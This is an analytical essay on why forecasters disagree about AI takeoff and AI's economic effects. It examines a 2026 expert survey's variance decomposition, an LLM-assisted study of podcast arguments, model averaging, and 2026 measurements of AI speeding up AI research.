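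Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar result from a test with an objective score. They asked recent AI models to discover a training technique as good as one human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This test also covered only one innovation, but its result suggests that finding new ideas is at least as much of an obstacle as the lack of a clear measure of success.

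Other evidence from the same autumn favours the mechanism in *AI 2027*. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they would previously have in two. It attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI complete 46% of several-hour research tasks but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

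AI is therefore already speeding up AI research, as the *AI 2027* team expected, while people still supply many of the new ideas. Judging by the joint essay, both sides expect this before strong AGI. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models.

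## Attempts to measure which disagreement dominates

The disputes described so far involve a few forecasters who published their reasoning in detail. Two studies from 2026 cover many more people and measure where they disagree, though neither directly compares disagreement over parameters with disagreement over model structure. One, a survey of economists, AI experts and forecasters, separates expectations about AI's capabilities from expectations about its economic effects. The other, an analysis of podcast interviews, counts the kinds of claim on which AI optimists and pessimists contradict each other.

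### Cunningham's claim

The economist Tom Cunningham, whose list of growth forecasts runs from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year, concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thought three economic questions mattered less: how much AI affects the economy today, how quickly people adopt it, and how well its services can replace human ones.

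Some of the forecasts on his list fit this claim. As Cunningham summarises it, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 work models one economy under several assumptions about AI. If AI can do every task within 20 years, growth rises about tenfold, to 18% a year. In another version, which Korinek and Suh call business as usual, AI never automates everything because the difficulty of tasks has no upper limit. The two versions differ only in the path of AI's abilities.

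Other forecasts fit less well. In an International Monetary Fund estimate for Europe, which uses Acemoglu's formula with almost the same inputs, regulation could remove more than 30% of the productivity gain. This difference comes from how much Europeans can use AI, regardless of what it can do elsewhere.

A list of published numbers is also weak evidence for either side, because each number combines a view about AI with a view about the economy. Some of the numbers aren't what the modelers themselves expect. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying that he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. To separate the two kinds of disagreement, someone has to ask the same people about both AI and the economy.

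### A survey that asked both questions

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 at AI companies and 25 at policy organisations), 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The organisers paid experts $100 an hour, but only about 3% of those invited completed it. They weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of the economists invited.

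The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all such jobs that would take five days, and robots can do the dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and can run robots in any home or factory.

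An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The organisers told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or other obstacles might delay its use. Each respondent then gave a probability for each scenario, a growth forecast for each, and an overall growth forecast. The economists answered as follows:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
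|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median forecast of annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61% but expected growth only slightly above its recent rate of 2.4%. Their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario was 3.5%, compared with 5.3% among AI experts. No group's median forecast was close to 30%.

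The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a blog post about the survey, adds that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build. Some economists also thought that rapid progress could reduce GDP by driving many people out of the workforce.

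### How the decomposition works

Two economists can give different overall forecasts because they assign different probabilities to rapid progress, or because they expect different growth from the same progress. Karger and colleagues separated these causes with the law of total variance. Variance measures spread, as the average squared distance from the mean. If the possible outcomes fall into groups, the law says that

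total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages.

If everyone were certain that growth would be 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% without it, all the variance would lie between the scenarios. If everyone instead expected the same average growth in every scenario but was unsure of the exact figure, all the variance would lie within the scenarios.

The calculation has four steps:

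1. Respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth, both overall and in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each set.
2. They worked out what each person's answers implied for the slow and moderate scenarios combined. If p is the probability of rapid progress, the overall average equals p times the rapid average plus (1 − p) times the average for the rest, so the last figure follows from the others. Between 11% and 21% of economists, depending on the question, gave answers that implied an impossible negative variance, and the calculation leaves them out.
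3. They pooled the curves, as if drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's curve.
4. They applied the law twice, first dividing the pooled outcomes by scenario and then by forecaster.

This gives four parts, shown here as percentages of total variance:

| Source of variance | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, growth to 2050 | AI experts, growth to 2050 | Economists, labour force participation in 2050 |
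|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1 | 19.4 | 31.1 | 39.7 |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' uncertainty about growth, which is typically much larger than the disagreement between them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about growth within a given scenario, so Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. They present this as evidence against Cunningham.

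The last two rows have simple formulas. Let G be the gap between pooled average growth in the rapid scenario and outside it. Then

- uncertainty about the scenario = G² × the average of p(1 − p);
- disagreement about the scenario = G² × the variance of p across forecasters.

The published figures for economists imply that G is about one percentage point and that the standard deviation of p, its typical distance from the average, is about eight percentage points. Disagreement about AI's progress therefore moves the growth forecast by about 0.08 points, while disagreement within scenarios moves it by about 0.6. The second effect is about seven times the first, but the shares in the table differ more than fiftyfold because variance is calculated from squared differences.

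Two other findings support the conclusion without relying on this calculation. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability predicted only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. In February 2026, a separate expert panel considered rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

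### What the 0.3% depends on

The share is so small mainly because the economists thought rapid progress would add only about a point to growth. Their median forecasts were 2.0% growth under slow progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Two people who accepted those forecasts could differ by at most 1.3 points, however strongly they disagreed about AI's abilities, and that is less than the range of forecasts on Cunningham's list.

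The method doesn't guarantee this result. Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters, one who gives rapid progress a 40% probability and expects 8% growth from it, and another who gives it 10% and expects 6%. Without rapid progress, both expect growth of 2.0 to 2.4%. In that example, disagreement about the scenario makes up 11% of total variance and disagreement within scenarios makes up 3%. Expected growth differs by more than five points between the scenarios, so the probability of rapid progress has a large effect on the overall forecast.

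Several features of the survey also make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, although the economists were most divided over the slow one: a quarter of them gave it a probability below 17%, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Suppose two economists at these quartiles accept the median growth forecast for each scenario and give rapid progress the average probability. Their average growth forecasts for the combined scenario would still differ by 0.3 percentage points, and the decomposition would count this as disagreement within a scenario. A spread of that size would account for roughly 2% of total variance, which is several times the 0.3%, but most of the 16.1% would remain.

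The dates cause a larger problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029. AI that reached the rapid level in late 2030 could not affect growth in those years, so even someone who expected an economic explosion might reasonably forecast little change. The later forecast avoids this problem but has another. The scenarios do not specify what happens to AI between 2030 and 2050, so two people who agree about 2030 may be imagining very different technology by 2045. The calculation again treats their disagreement as economic. This limitation matters more here than in a study of ordinary growth, because takeoff forecasts are largely about what happens after AI reaches a level like the rapid one.

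Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were ambiguous too. Each one combined research, coding and robotics, so two people who both assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI capabilities. Based on the written explanations, they judge that the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. But those respondents could still have differed in how much slower they assumed robotics would be, and slow progress there would matter a great deal for growth. Ambiguity probably explains some of the 16.1%, although it would have to explain nearly all of it to reverse the ranking.

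Some of the disagreement within scenarios comes from economists' differing views on trade wars, immigration and an ageing population, which have little to do with AI. Even in the slow scenario, the middle half of their forecasts ran from 1.5% to 2.2%, compared with 2.9% to 4.5% in the rapid scenario. Assuming powerful AI therefore widened the disagreement, but part of the 16.1% would exist without that assumption.

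The survey also had few respondents who expected explosive growth. Some experts forecast growth well above 10% a year, but Karger and colleagues capped forecasts at that rate when pooling them so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. Without the cap, the gap between scenarios and the disagreement within the rapid scenario would both be larger, and either could increase by more than the other. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently, and that their sample may miss the industry's most extreme views about AI. The answers are also becoming dated, because respondents gave them before the steep rise in Anthropic's use of AI for research during 2026.

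### Two forecasters who disagree about both

An invented example shows how much depends on who is in the sample. Dora and Emil both expect growth of 2.4% a year unless AI progress is rapid. Dora gives rapid progress a probability of 14% and expects 3.5% growth if it happens, much like the economists in the survey. Emil gives it 60% and expects 15%. Their overall forecasts are:

- Dora: 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.4 = 2.6%
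- Emil: 0.60 × 15 + 0.40 × 2.4 = 10.0%

The gap is 7.4 points. Because each forecast multiplies one number by the other, the result of a swap test depends on the starting point, as it did for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel:

| Number taken from the other forecaster | Dora's forecast rises by | Emil's forecast falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 0.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 1.6 points | 6.9 points |
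| Both | 7.4 points | 7.4 points |

If Dora accepts only Emil's probability, her forecast rises by just half a point. If she accepts only his growth figure, it rises by 1.6 points. The remaining 5.3 points of the gap between their forecasts appear only if she accepts both. Dora could therefore fairly call arguing about AI's progress a waste of time. But the argument is very important for Emil, because accepting her probability would close more than three quarters of the gap.

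If Dora and Emil were the only respondents, the survey's formulas would attribute 57% of their disagreement to growth within the rapid scenario and 43% to the probability of that scenario. For the real economists, the same formulas give a split of about 98 to 2. The results differ because the two-person sample includes someone who thinks rapid progress would transform the economy.

This partly reconciles the survey with Cunningham, whose claim may be right about people like Emil while the survey is right about people like Dora. Cunningham's list includes models in which AI can replace almost all human labour, and people who accept those models resemble Emil. They disagree mostly about when such AI will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for instance, agree that AI able to match top experts at nearly everything would change the world quickly, but they publish different dates for it. People like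 Dora expect little from even very capable AI, so its arrival date hardly matters to their forecasts, and they disagree mostly about everything else that affects growth.

They still conflict on one point. Karger and colleagues read Cunningham as saying that forecasters largely share the same economic logic and differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. If so, economists asked to assume very capable AI should have moved towards Korinek and Suh's forecasts. They forecast growth of 3.3% for the 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s, while Korinek and Suh's model gives 18%. Some of this difference comes from the scenarios, because the model assumes that AI can do every task, whereas the survey's rapid scenario assumes only "most", and the remaining tasks can hold back growth. But the rapid scenario also includes robots that can help in any factory and AI researchers that finish years of work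 in months. A fivefold difference in growth from such similar technology looks like a real disagreement about economics.

### Neither half is the same as structure

It would be easy to read the survey as showing that forecasters disagree about model structure, with AI's progress as a parameter and its economic effects as the model. But disputes of both kinds occur on each side of the survey's division:

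| | Different numbers in one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do | How quickly AI's research taste improves, for Kokotajlo and Lifland | Whether companies can develop strong AGI without learning from its use across society, for *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* |
| What AI would do to the economy | What share of tasks AI affects, for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel | Whether extra output leads to further growth, for Acemoglu's formula and the models that produce an explosion |

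The survey shows that the bottom row matters more to its respondents than the top row. It provides no information about the columns, because respondents reported the growth they expected, not the model behind it. If one economist expects 3% growth in the rapid scenario and another expects 6%, they may both multiply the share of tasks AI can do by the share firms will automate, and disagree only about the second number. Or the second economist may believe that firms will reinvest the gains in more AI, a loop the first left out.

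The economists' written explanations help only a little in distinguishing the two kinds of disagreement. Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify and count the themes in them, and checked the themes by hand. The most common theme was slow adoption, which economists can express as a different parameter value or a different model structure. In Acemoglu's formula it is a lower percentage of tasks automated within ten years, while in Clara's forecast it is a separate delay that Ada's model does not contain. The theme counts show which causes economists had in mind, but not how they connected them.

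A survey could measure disagreement over model structure by running a swap test on its respondents. It would ask each economist for the share of tasks firms will automate, the saving on each and how much extra output they would reinvest, then put all the answers through one model. Any remaining difference between the model's results and the economists' own forecasts would have to come from something the model leaves out. Karger and colleagues collected something close to one of these inputs, the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast was 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050. The increase suggests that they expected slow adoption even of AI that was already better than people at most tasks.

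### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong examined people's arguments instead of their numerical forecasts. They analysed interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. The study concerns opinions about AI's risks, but it is relevant here because it distinguishes claims about causes from other kinds of claim.

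Language models did most of the work. At each stage, one model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic analysed the text independently, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The process had four main stages:

1. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects on society.
2. They extracted each conclusion and the premises supporting it, including premises the guest had left unstated. They labelled every premise as a current or past fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or an evaluation of what is good or bad.
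3. They paired each optimistic argument on a topic with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged whether one person could hold both conclusions.
4. For pairs that conflicted, they looked for the specific premises that were incompatible. They called a divergence a "root" if it did not depend on any other, and a derivative one if settling a root would remove it.

This produced 7,526 conflicting pairs about whether AI threatens humanity's existence and 869 about whether it threatens employment. Most of the speakers never debated each other, and the models compared only their statements from separate interviews.

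The table shows the average share of each kind of divergence in a pair, in per cent:

| Kind of divergence | Existential risk, all | Existential risk, roots | Employment, all | Employment, roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 36.9 | 40.1 | 33.0 | 37.8 |
| Forecast | 25.3 | 25.7 | 51.1 | 47.8 |
| Factual | 18.7 | 19.0 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Evaluative | 16.1 | 11.1 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Definitional | 3.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

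Koçak and colleagues compare these shares with how often each kind of premise appears in the arguments. In the debate about existential risk, facts make up 39% of premises but only 19% of root divergences, whereas forecasts make up 11% of premises and 26% of roots. Optimists and pessimists therefore contradict each other about facts less than their use of facts would suggest. Causal claims are also overrepresented among roots, by 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9). The interval accounts for each argument appearing in many pairs.

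Values play a fairly small part in both debates. This finding accounts for some unstated values, because the models inferred many premises that speakers left unstated, including 42.5% of all the evaluations recorded. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. The experts converged very little, but the project also traced their disagreement more to forecasts and causal beliefs than to values.

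### How well the labels fit

Two doctoral students checked how well the models extracted arguments. They first extracted arguments by hand from 30 of the summaries, then compared theirs with the models' output. One or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments from an early version. After improvements, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented.

This is good evidence that the models can turn a summary into a list of premises. It is much weaker evidence for the percentages in the table, which depend on later judgements that the students did not check, about which premises contradict each other, what kind of contradiction each one is, and which ones are roots. The students' check also started from summaries that language models had written. Koçak and colleagues inspected 31 divergences whose labels fell outside the five categories and found that different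 ways of treating the ambiguous ones hardly changed the results, but there were more than 21,000 divergences in total.

Even if every label is right, the labels "causal" and "forecast" do not correspond to structural and parametric disagreement. A causal claim can be about whether an effect exists or how strong it is, and a model would represent that strength as a parameter. A forecast may be the output of a whole model that the speaker never describes. One of the study's comparisons shows the difficulty. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argues that developers can manage catastrophic risks as they gradually improve AI, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence.

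The models found seven divergences between them, three of which were roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (forecast);
- whether well-behaved AI systems could make failures caused by rogue ones recoverable (causal);
- whether humanity's record of developing countermeasures applies to risks that allow no second chance (factual).

The other four depended on the forecast, which anyone who models takeoff would regard as a result that needs explaining. LeCun might expect gradual progress because he thinks r is low, thinks research needs scarce computing power, or rejects the idea of a self-improvement loop altogether. The analysis can't go further than the speaker's argument, so it records the same forecast divergence in all three cases.

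People also have little reason to state numbers in conversation. A podcast guest is unlikely to name a value for the elasticity of substitution, so this method would probably miss many parameter disagreements. Counting contradictions also does not measure how much each one matters. Ada and Ben disagree only about r, yet that moves their forecasts nine years apart. Ten small causal disputes might together move a forecast by less. The large share of causal claims is at most loose support for Kokotajlo's view that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about parameters.

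### From AI risk to takeoff

Much of the debate about existential risk concerns matters other than takeoff. Koçak and colleagues grouped the arguments by causal story, then sorted the stories under a set of underlying questions. One question is how quickly decisive AI capability can emerge, and 21 optimistic and 35 pessimistic arguments fall under it. Others are whether people can control AI's motives, whether the main danger is human misuse, and whether AI will protect humanity or replace it. Two people could agree exactly on takeoff speed and still disagree on all three. The published shares of causal and forecast divergences cover the whole debate, so nobody can use them to infer the shares for takeoff alone.

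Koçak and colleagues describe the takeoff question as one of "competing forecasts and physical models", which sounds like both kinds of disagreement. The arguments under that question are mostly general. In ten of the 21 optimistic arguments, the claim is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Many of the pessimistic ones are about what would happen if AI improved quickly, such as safety work falling behind, rather than why it would improve quickly.

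Arguments like those in the published takeoff models are rare on the podcast. Only two of the optimistic arguments include the claim that self-improvement would have to wait years for computing infrastructure to be built. Only one speaker makes the optimistic argument that improving one part of a complex system creates bottlenecks elsewhere, citing the exponentially greater resources that science uses to produce steady progress. This argument is close to the dispute over β and σ, which takes up much of the technical literature.

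The employment debate is closer to the survey's subject. Optimists mostly argue that new jobs have replaced old ones before, while some pessimists reply that AI can do the thinking that earlier machines left to people. In one comparison, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They differ over whether the gains will be widely shared, whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and how much the harm to them should count. Like most of the surveyed economists' disagreement, theirs is about what follows once AI is assumed to be capable. But they are arguing about who benefits, and two people could disagree completely about that while expecting the same growth and takeoff speed.

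## What evidence could settle each kind of disagreement

Surveys and interviews can record what forecasters disagree about, but they can't establish who is right. Two forecasters who share a model but dispute an input can settle the disagreement by measuring that input. If they use different models, they need to find an event to which the models give different probabilities and see whether it happens. Many such events are years away, so people who must decide sooner can use a weighted average of the models' forecasts.

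### Measuring the inputs that matter

A parameter is worth measuring when its plausible values lead to very different forecasts and a study could narrow the range at reasonable cost. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute strongly affects forecasts, but company data have so far done little to narrow its plausible range.

In his AXRP interview, Lifland called the speed at which AI's research taste improves the most important parameter behind a fast explosion, and said essentially nobody had studied it publicly. He suggested testing how well AI predicts the results of experiments. *TasteVal* has since provided some of the evidence he wanted. In the interview, he also wished more critics would pick the parameter they thought his team had estimated worst and write up why.

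Time horizons are an example of how measurement error carries through to a forecast. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve relating an AI's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task, and estimates most of those times by paying people to attempt the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

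If horizons double every 3.6 months, that factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only a little over four months. A 10% error in the doubling time would have about the same effect over ten doublings. Both errors are small compared with the disagreement over how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, which Lifland once put at 130 years and Kokotajlo at three. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger testers attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and make the doubling time wrong too.

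### Averaging over structures

A forecaster who is unsure which model is right can give each one a weight and calculate

P(F) = w₁ × P(F given model 1) + w₂ × P(F given model 2) + …

Here F is the event being forecast, such as a fast takeoff, and each w is the probability that its model is right. These weights add up to 1. Each model's probability of F already averages over its uncertain parameters, so the formula separates uncertainty about parameters from uncertainty about which model is right.

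Climate researchers separate parameter disagreement from model-structure disagreement with two kinds of study. In one, they run a single climate model many times with different values for poorly known quantities, such as how fast ice falls through clouds. In the other, they compare models from different institutes under the same emissions assumptions. Takeoff forecasters have often varied the parameters of a single model but have rarely compared several models on the same inputs.

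In an invented example, a planner, Fay, gives equal weight to two models. In the loop model, AI research feeds on itself, and the probability of a fast takeoff is 80%. In the bottleneck model, outside limits hold progress back, and the probability is 5%. Her overall probability is the average, 42.5%. One parameter in the loop model is uncertain and equally likely to be low or high. The model's probability of a fast takeoff is 65% in one case and 95% in the other.

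| What Fay learns | Her probability of a fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 42.5% |
| The parameter is low | 35% |
| The parameter is high | 50% |
| The bottleneck model is right | 5% |
| The loop model is right | 80% |

Learning the parameter moves Fay's forecast by 7.5 percentage points, while learning the structure moves it by 37.5. If she would pay for expensive preparations only when her forecast is above 60%, no measurement of the parameter could change her decision.

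That result depends on her weights. If she gives the loop model a weight of w, learning the parameter moves her forecast by 15 × w points, while learning the structure typically moves it by 75 × √(w × (1 − w)) points (one standard deviation). The two are equal when w is about 96%, so someone more confident than that in the loop model should measure the parameter first. This may be part of why people inside a modelling tradition ask for better parameter estimates while its critics ask for other evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that prediction efforts will be misdirected until the field gets better at measuring the present and testing rival causal explanations.

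Evidence can also help Fay without settling which model structure is right. By Bayes' rule, each model's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to what happened. An observation that is 1.5 times as likely under the loop model changes her weights to 60% for that model and 40% for the other. This raises her forecast to 50%, the same level it would reach if she learned that the high parameter value was correct. An observation to which both models assigned the same probability doesn't change the weights, however impressive it is.

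The formula's main limitation is that every model in it may be wrong. Fay's weights add up to 1 only because she assumed that one of her two models is right. If she allows a 20% chance that neither is, her forecast could be anything from 34% to 54%, and her models can't narrow that range. Updating the weights doesn't reveal whether both models are wrong. Suppose an event occurs that had a 4% chance under the loop model and a 1% chance under the bottleneck model. Bayes' rule raises the loop model's weight from 50% to 80%, even though the event was very unlikely under that model too.

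The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast used model averaging only in part. As Lifland and colleagues describe, each of the three forecasters assigned weights to three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, and the model combined the results. Lifland's combined forecast had a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. But the weights applied only to this milestone. A single set of equations generated everything after it, so the forecast did not average across competing models of takeoff.

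### Capability measurements from 2026

People most want to distinguish the account in *AI 2027*, which resembles Fay's loop model, from the normal technology account, which resembles her bottleneck model. Several results from the second half of 2026 look relevant, but how much each result should shift the weights on the two accounts depends on what they had predicted.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizons METR measures were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR needed harder tasks to measure this because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

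This result is useful evidence about one parameter, the doubling time. In April, Kokotajlo had set it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Ten doublings take 45 months at Lifland's value and 36 months at the new value of 3.6. But the result barely helps distinguish between the two model structures, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to reach expert scores on most benchmarks within a few years.

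METR's new tasks that call for judgement test the disputed point more directly. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised. Kinniment and colleagues, however, found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

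Both accounts can explain a weakness in judgement. In the AI Futures Model, the weakness is a low level of research taste, which rises as effective compute grows. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people and machines acquire judgement by seeing results in practice, so computing power alone would not supply it. Later measurements would therefore be more informative than this one. *AI 2027* would be favoured if judgement improved as fast in fields where AI has hardly any practical experience as it did elsewhere, and the normal-technology account would be favoured if judgement improved only where companies had collected results from real use.

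Time horizons estimated from ordinary work are far shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Extending METR's trend to the start of September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The paper also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly since June than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

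A gap this large suggests that benchmark tasks are a poor guide to everyday research, as METR warns. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. But the 80% threshold may exaggerate the gap. If a fifth of researchers' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, even a perfect AI could not succeed at more than 80% of them, and its measured horizon could be close to zero. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are far ahead of the other two companies'. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, because a constant share of impossible requests would not by itself produce it. It is modest evidence that progress on benchmarks translates slowly into real work.

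### Whether research has sped up

The forecast in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and by late 2026 companies had begun to measure this directly. Their results conflict. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

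The finding fits both structures, because the loop model would also have predicted little speed-up from that level of automation. Suppose AI could do 12% of coding tasks without people, in unlimited quantities. With the AI Futures Model's tight bottlenecks between tasks (a ρ of −2), total coding output would rise by at most 21% (a factor of 1/0.88^1.5), and research would gain less because it also needs experiments. The 12% is a rough stand-in for the level of automation, since AI also saves people time on changes they steer.

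The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains on 29 November. He may have been referring to a later period than the October report covered, or he may have counted any use of AI to build its successors as recursive self-improvement. His remark should not count for much without a figure to compare with the index.

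METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, points the other way. METR compared the pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). However, a bottleneck might not show yet at a twofold pace. Research that could reach at most five times today's speed would look much the same at this stage as research with no limit.

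If the central estimate is right, it is the strongest evidence of the year for the research loop in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed in the joint essay that automating parts of research would speed it up, but not dramatically. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The low end of METR's range is not far from Google's result.

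OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) falls between the two. It reported in September that OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, and that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow less than these measures because research has many other bottlenecks, and both structures predict the same.

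### From more code to more output

The same question arises outside AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes their results.

Narayanan and Kapoor's four-stage account predicts this kind of loss between a capability and its effects. But the *AI 2027* team also accepts that, before strong AGI, people and processes limit the gain from automating one task. The finding is evidence against models in which extra code turns directly into extra products, but neither side uses such a model.

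A rise in releases also does not determine the value of a parameter such as the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a release requires coding and other work, combined by the constant-elasticity formula, and that coding became 2.8 times as plentiful while the other work stayed the same. A 30% rise in releases would fit an elasticity of 1 if coding has a weight of about 25%, or an elasticity of 0.5 if the weight is about 36%. Distinguishing between these would require data from firms with very different amounts of AI coding. The downloads are more informative about Moll and Imas's warning that extra output raises growth only if somebody wants it.

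Productivity statistics are even less direct evidence about the causes in dispute. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Erdil and Barnett give an average of 1.9% for 1988 to 2022. A difference of 0.2 percentage points over one year can't distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from Aghion and Bunel's, let alone identify AI as the cause. It also isn't evidence for or against *AI 2027*, in which the economy changes little until AI has automated AI research. A forecaster who expected rapid adoption in 2026 should lower their estimate of its speed, but in most growth models that speed is a parameter, not part of the structure.

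### A result the model nearly ruled out

METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to replace its August forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They get this figure by crediting AI with 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 is about 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

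An outcome with a 4% chance sometimes happens. But if a rival structure had given it a 20% chance, seeing it would multiply the odds in that structure's favour by five, under Bayes' rule. The outcome is also less surprising if METR's estimate is too high. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

The forecasters first kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated run that did not match the 1.7 figure. They also tried simpler extrapolations. The table shows each method's predicted arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human researchers obsolete.

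| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, runs matching a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing speed-up per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

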